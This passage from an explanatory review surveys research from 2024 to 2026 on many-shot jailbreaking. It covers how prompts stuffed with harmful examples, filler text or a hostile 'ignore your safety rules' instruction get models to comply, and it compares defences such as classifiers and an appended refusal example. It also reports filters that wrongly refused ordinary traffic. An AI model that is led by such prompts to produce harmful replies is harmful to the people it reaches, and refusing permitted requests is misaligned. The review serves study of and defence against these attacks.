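The early version was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on the Claude website. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computation required. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Filters that cover many subjects can cause many more false refusals. For example, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's newer filter, Llama Guard 3, cut violations in English by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals.

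Anthropic's researchers later found ways around the first generation of classifiers. Some attackers got the model to write replies that looked harmless without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore describe a system that evaluates the reply together with the prompt. To reduce computation, the system uses a simple detector to check the model's internal activations during every conversation and sends only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier.

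In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Testers spent an estimated 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but no single method that worked on all eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues do not report results for many-shot attacks separately in their main findings. When they tested the activation detector on stored jailbreaks, they cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, while the longest attacks in the original paper approached 70,000.

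The new classifier reads the whole conversation, including the attacker's examples, so those examples could in principle affect its output, a risk that the old design avoided. The testing makes an easy bypass unlikely, but only for the weapons topics that the system covers. The system was not designed to stop the insults, deception or discrimination that Anil and colleagues elicited from Claude 2.0.

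### A refusal at the end of the prompt

In May 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues revisited the simplest kind of defence, adding text to the prompt, in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They placed one fixed example of a harmful request and its refusal after the user's final question. On HarmBench, which the 2024 paper also used, this reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5% to 4.2%.

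The position of the example was crucial. The same example reduced the success rate only to 58% at the start of the prompt and to 42.5% in the middle. This may explain why, in the original paper, 20 refusals placed before the user's text barely helped but a warning placed both before and after it worked very well. The warning may have worked better because it also came last.

Chen and colleagues also found that the defence raised Llama's wrongful refusals only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another, while scores on long-document tests fell by less than half a point. MUSE, which fine-tunes models against harmful conversations, left the attack's success rate at 25% and raised wrongful refusals on the first test to 28%. Adding one refusal example therefore looks promising for a company that controls the final prompt, but all four attacks in the main tests predate the defence,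 and an attacker who knows about the example might find a way to neutralise it.

Chen and colleagues' main table and text disagree on some numbers. The table gives the 63.5% result for attacks of 32 shots, but the text gives it as Llama's peak, reached at 64. For Qwen2.5-7B, the table gives 39.5% at 32 shots, while the text describes a rise from 22% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. The reduction is large either way, but the results are a poor basis for estimating how fast the attack strengthens with more shots.

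Without the added example, larger commercial models in the same experiments were far more resistant than the small open ones. Many-shot attacks succeeded about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 shots, they succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so these figures are not a reliable guide to models released in 2026.

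## Experiments that tested the paper's explanation, 2024 to 2026

Anil and colleagues attributed many-shot jailbreaking to ordinary in-context learning, in which the model imitates the examples in its prompt. A rival explanation from 2025 holds that safety training works less well in long prompts of any kind, and that the harmful examples matter mainly because they make the prompt longer. Harmless text of the same length should work about as well as harmful examples if length is the cause, but much less well if the model is imitating the examples.

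### Evidence for imitation

The jailbreaking paper's original evidence for its explanation was that harmless tasks follow the same power law. In April 2024, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, by Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also found that models keep getting better at ordinary tasks over hundreds of examples. Such models could plausibly learn bad behaviour from a long prompt too, but this finding is only indirect evidence for the explanation.

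Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the idea of imitation into a formula. As in the earlier mixture models of Wolf, Wei and their colleagues, each example is evidence about which behaviour the prompt calls for. With two candidate behaviours, harmful and default, the probability of a harmful answer after $n$ shots is

$$\frac{\rho_h P_h^{\,sn+1} + \rho_d P_d^{\,sn+1}}{\rho_h P_h^{\,sn} + \rho_d P_d^{\,sn}}$$

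Here $\rho_h$ and $\rho_d$ are the weights of the harmful and default behaviours before any examples, $P_h$ and $P_d$ are the probabilities of a harmful answer under each behaviour, and $s$ is how much the model learns from one shot. As an invented example, suppose that $P_h$ is 0.8, $P_d$ is 0.4 and $s$ is 1. Each shot doubles the odds in favour of the harmful behaviour, so if those odds start at one to a thousand, they are about even after ten shots. If safety training makes the starting odds a thousand times lower, the attacker needs only ten more shots.

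Arora and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions and behave safely. The trained version initially gave harmful behaviour less weight, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. This supports the original claim that fine-tuning only delays the attack. In small models trained from scratch, supervised fine-tuning mostly changed these initial weights, while a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers also changed the model's knowledge of each task. Some kinds of training may therefore do more than delay the attack.

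The Bayesian formula fits real models about as well as the power law does. Across seven Llama and Gemma models, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a simple S-shaped curve, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but that test used only the small models. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that language models reason by Bayesian inference.

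A later version of the theory made a more demanding prediction. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used the formula

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + am + \gamma n^{\beta}$$

where $p$ is the probability of an answer that matches the target personality and $b$ reflects the model's starting tendency. The last term is the evidence from $n$ examples, with $\beta$ below 1 because each new example adds less than the one before. The term $am$ is the effect of activation steering, which means adding a vector of strength $m$ to the model's internal activations to push it towards a behaviour. The formula implies that behaviour changes slowly at first, then suddenly, then levels off.

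Bigelow and colleagues reproduced the many-shot curve on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about psychopathy and four other traits. Their formula predicted how many examples would tip the model into the new personality at each steering strength, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual tipping points. They found a similar curve on a harmless task from the DeepMind paper, in which the model has to learn swapped sentiment labels, so examples can also override a habit unrelated to safety.

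These experiments are good evidence that models imitate examples, but they cover only a limited range. Bigelow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected the model to master within 128 examples, and the answers were single words. The experiments do not show what happens in much longer prompts or when the model has to write out a harmful reply.

### Filling the prompt with harmless text

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (May 2025), Sangyeop Kim, Yohan Lee and colleagues tested the rival explanation. They attacked Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They chose 50 clearly harmful requests, after discarding any that models had answered without a jailbreak. They ran each experiment five times, with the examples in a different order each time, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies.

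In most of the experiments, the prompt opened with a hostile instruction telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The researchers filled the rest of the prompt with harmful examples, harmless examples, essays or meaningless placeholder text. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 70B with the hostile instruction, by approximate prompt length in tokens. The long examples had about 1,000 tokens each, the medium ones 250 and the short ones 60.

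| Content of the prompt | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, long | 61% | 6% | 2% | 3% | 88% |
| Harmful examples, medium | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 85% |
| Harmful examples, short | 62% | 68% | 23% | 31% | 80% |
| Harmless examples, medium | 90% | 45% | 1% | 0% | 33% |
| Meaningless examples, medium | 61% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| Essays | 21% | 91% | 47% | 17% | 15% |
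| Meaningless prose | 47% | 56% | 28% | 29% | 95% |

The success rate rose, fell and rose again as examples were added, whereas with Claude 2.0 it had climbed steadily. With medium-length harmful examples, it rose from 3% with no examples to 49% with two, fell to 4% with eight, stayed at about that level or lower up to 256, and jumped to 85% with 512. Several other models showed the same early rise and fall, but not all of them showed the later rise.

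These results are compatible with the power law, which describes the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood kept falling as they added examples, while the attack's success rate stayed close to zero. Ackerman and Panickssery had replicated the power law on the same model. The law can therefore hold while the attack fails, so it predicts danger less well than Anil and colleagues hoped. Some of the decline it describes may never lead to a successful attack within the context window.

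Kim and colleagues concluded that the length of the prompt matters more than the number of examples. Their results at 128,000 tokens support this, since attacks with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones all succeeded 80% to 88% of the time. But at 8,000 tokens, attacks with 128 short examples succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 2% for 32 medium ones and 6% for eight long ones. The researchers interpret such differences as a change in when the attack starts to fail, but the number or size of the examples still clearly mattered over much of the range of prompt lengths.

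The results with meaningless text are the hardest to explain by imitation. Placeholder prose contains no compliant assistant to copy, yet it produced a 95% success rate on the 70B model, higher than any harmful set in the table. Harmless examples are weaker evidence for the length explanation. They beat harmful ones of the same size in short prompts but did much worse at full length, where the success rate was 33% for harmless examples, 68% for an equal mixture and 85% for harmful ones. Imitation would predict that order, but Qwen 2.5 7B did not follow it, with rates of 71%, 50% and 87% respectively.

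#### Variety of examples and model size

Anil and colleagues had found that varied examples could jailbreak Claude 2.0 on a new topic when examples from one narrow topic could not. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for variety. At full length on Llama 3.1 70B, examples about crime alone succeeded every time, compared with 85% for the varied set. The exception was discrimination, where single-topic examples succeeded 43% of the time. Examples about discrimination alone had also failed in the 2024 experiment.

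Two differences between the experiments could explain this. The 2024 team tested whether examples transfer to one particular category left out of the prompt, while Kim and colleagues averaged results over a fixed set of requests. The later study also took most of its examples from public datasets, whereas the 2024 team generated new ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that variety may help only when the examples are unfamiliar to the model, but they did not test this. If they are right, attackers would need a supply of new harmful text.

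Their results on model size are just as mixed. With 512 medium-length harmful examples, the 3B and 8B Llama models never complied and the 70B model complied 85% of the time. The order was reversed in the Qwen family, where the 7B model complied 87% of the time, the 14B model 14% and the 72B model 4%. Larger models may well learn faster from a prompt, as the 2024 paper reported for some tasks, but size alone doesn't predict which models an attack will work on. Differences in safety training could easily outweigh the effect of size. Arora and colleagues found that, among the small models they trained from scratch, the larger ones needed more fine-tuning before the unwanted behaviour became hard to bring back.

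### Why the two sets of results conflict

Much of the early rise in success came from the hostile instruction. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with a neutral one, Llama 3.1 70B complied at most 6% of the time with up to 256 harmful examples, but 78% of the time with 512. Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar jump, from 10% to 92%, while the other models stayed at 22% or below even at full length. So a little extra text of almost any kind can help a hostile instruction succeed, but this doesn't show that harmless text can jailbreak a model on its own. For the Llama and Qwen models, the researchers report filler results only with the hostile instruction, so the comparison that would best separate the two explanations is missing.

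Meta's training against many-shot attacks could explain another part of the conflict, because it may have suppressed imitation in Llama 3.1 without fixing other weaknesses. Kim and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this well. In the base version, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as imitation predicts. After instruction training, the model resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. Studies of Llama 3.1 may therefore underestimate how much imitation contributes to these attacks on models without such training.

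The 70B results also cast doubt on how far Meta's defence extends. The 70B model resisted the attack at 256 examples, the number Meta had used to test the 405B model, but failed at 512. Meta may have used too few examples to reveal the same weakness in the 405B model, although the larger model could be more robust.

Kim and colleagues' near-zero results for the 8B model are much lower than those of other studies. Many-shot attacks on the same model succeeded up to 63.5% of the time in tests by Chen and colleagues and 45% of the time in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The format of the examples may explain the difference. The template in Kim and colleagues' paper labels the speakers with the plain words "User" and "Assistant". If they used it in that form, the prompts lacked the model's own speaker tags, and Ackerman and Panickssery had found that the 8B model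 refuses nearly all harmful requests when those tags are missing. Kim and colleagues also chose requests that models reliably refuse, which would also have lowered the rate.

The jump at 128,000 tokens also needs caution because it comes at the very end of the context window, where models often stop working properly. Arora and colleagues discarded the last 10% of each window because many of their models degraded there, so their smooth curves exclude the region where Kim and colleagues saw the largest change. Kim and colleagues tested no lengths between about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, so their results can't show whether success rose gradually or only at the limit.

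*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) warns that some automatic judges count harmful text that a failing model merely repeats from the examples. Using a measure designed to avoid this, the researchers still found that ordinary models' replies became more harmful as the number of examples rose from 0 to 256, so the 2024 finding doesn't depend on a lenient judge.

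### Two separate weaknesses

The results make most sense if long prompts expose two weaknesses. Models imitate behaviour shown in the prompt, and their refusals become unreliable when a prompt is very long or contains a lot of other material. A many-shot attack can exploit both. Training against harmful examples would then reduce the first weakness but not necessarily the second, which is roughly what happened with Llama 3.1.

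Models appear to differ in which weakness matters more. Kim and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with its safety filters turned off. Attacks with 512 examples succeeded 31% of the time when the examples were harmful and varied, 3% when one harmless example was repeated, and 1% when one harmful example was repeated. Length can't explain these differences, which support the original claim about variety. Shah and colleagues found that long harmless text weakened refusals far more when it was on the topic of the request than when it was unrelated. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, harmful examples still worked better than harmless text on the topic, so neither length nor imitation is a complete explanation.

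Other tests of long prompts found that length affects models in different ways. In *LongSafety* (2025), a benchmark of safety in long contexts, Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text got longer. GPT-4o became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Some models refused harmful tasks more often after the researchers added padding, which a general decay of safety training would not produce.

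Research on safety classifiers suggests why filler might help an attacker. *LongGuard* (2026) found that surrounding unsafe text with harmless material reduced the share that classifiers caught from 76% at 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. When repeated unsafe text filled the same space, detection at 32,000 tokens was 42 percentage points higher. Most of the drop therefore came from dilution, and a smaller part from length. Chat models may not refuse requests the way classifiers detect them. If they do, dilution would explain the success of filler better than the success of harmful examples, which make the prompt more obviously harmful as it grows.

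The most direct recent evidence for imitation comes from experiments that present the same harmful text in different ways. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of dangerous advice about finance or extreme sports, either as an assistant's past answers or as documents to consult. They then asked unrelated questions and counted misaligned replies, such as ones expressing harmful values. The rate of such replies stayed below 1% with documents and was 30 to 32 percentage points higher with past answers. When the researchers told the model to continue in the style of the financial documents, the rate rose from 0% to 68%.

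Prompt length can't explain this gap, because the prompts were short and contained the same advice. The gap depended on whether the model treated the advice as behaviour to continue. However, several other recent models showed no gap, and Liu and colleagues measured a general change in character, not compliance with a harmful request.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) extends the case for imitation to models that take in images as well as text. Attacks succeeded more often as the researchers increased the number of harmful examples, their severity or their share of the prompt. Harmless examples made attacks less successful, as the Bayesian account predicts. Kim and colleagues found the opposite in short prompts to Llama.

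How imitation works inside the model is still unsettled. Chen and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the mechanism of many-shot jailbreaking "remains unexplained", and proposed that harmful examples act like temporary fine-tuning, gradually shifting the model away from its safety training. This is compatible with the Bayesian formulas, which describe how behaviour changes with the number of examples but not the internal process that causes the change.
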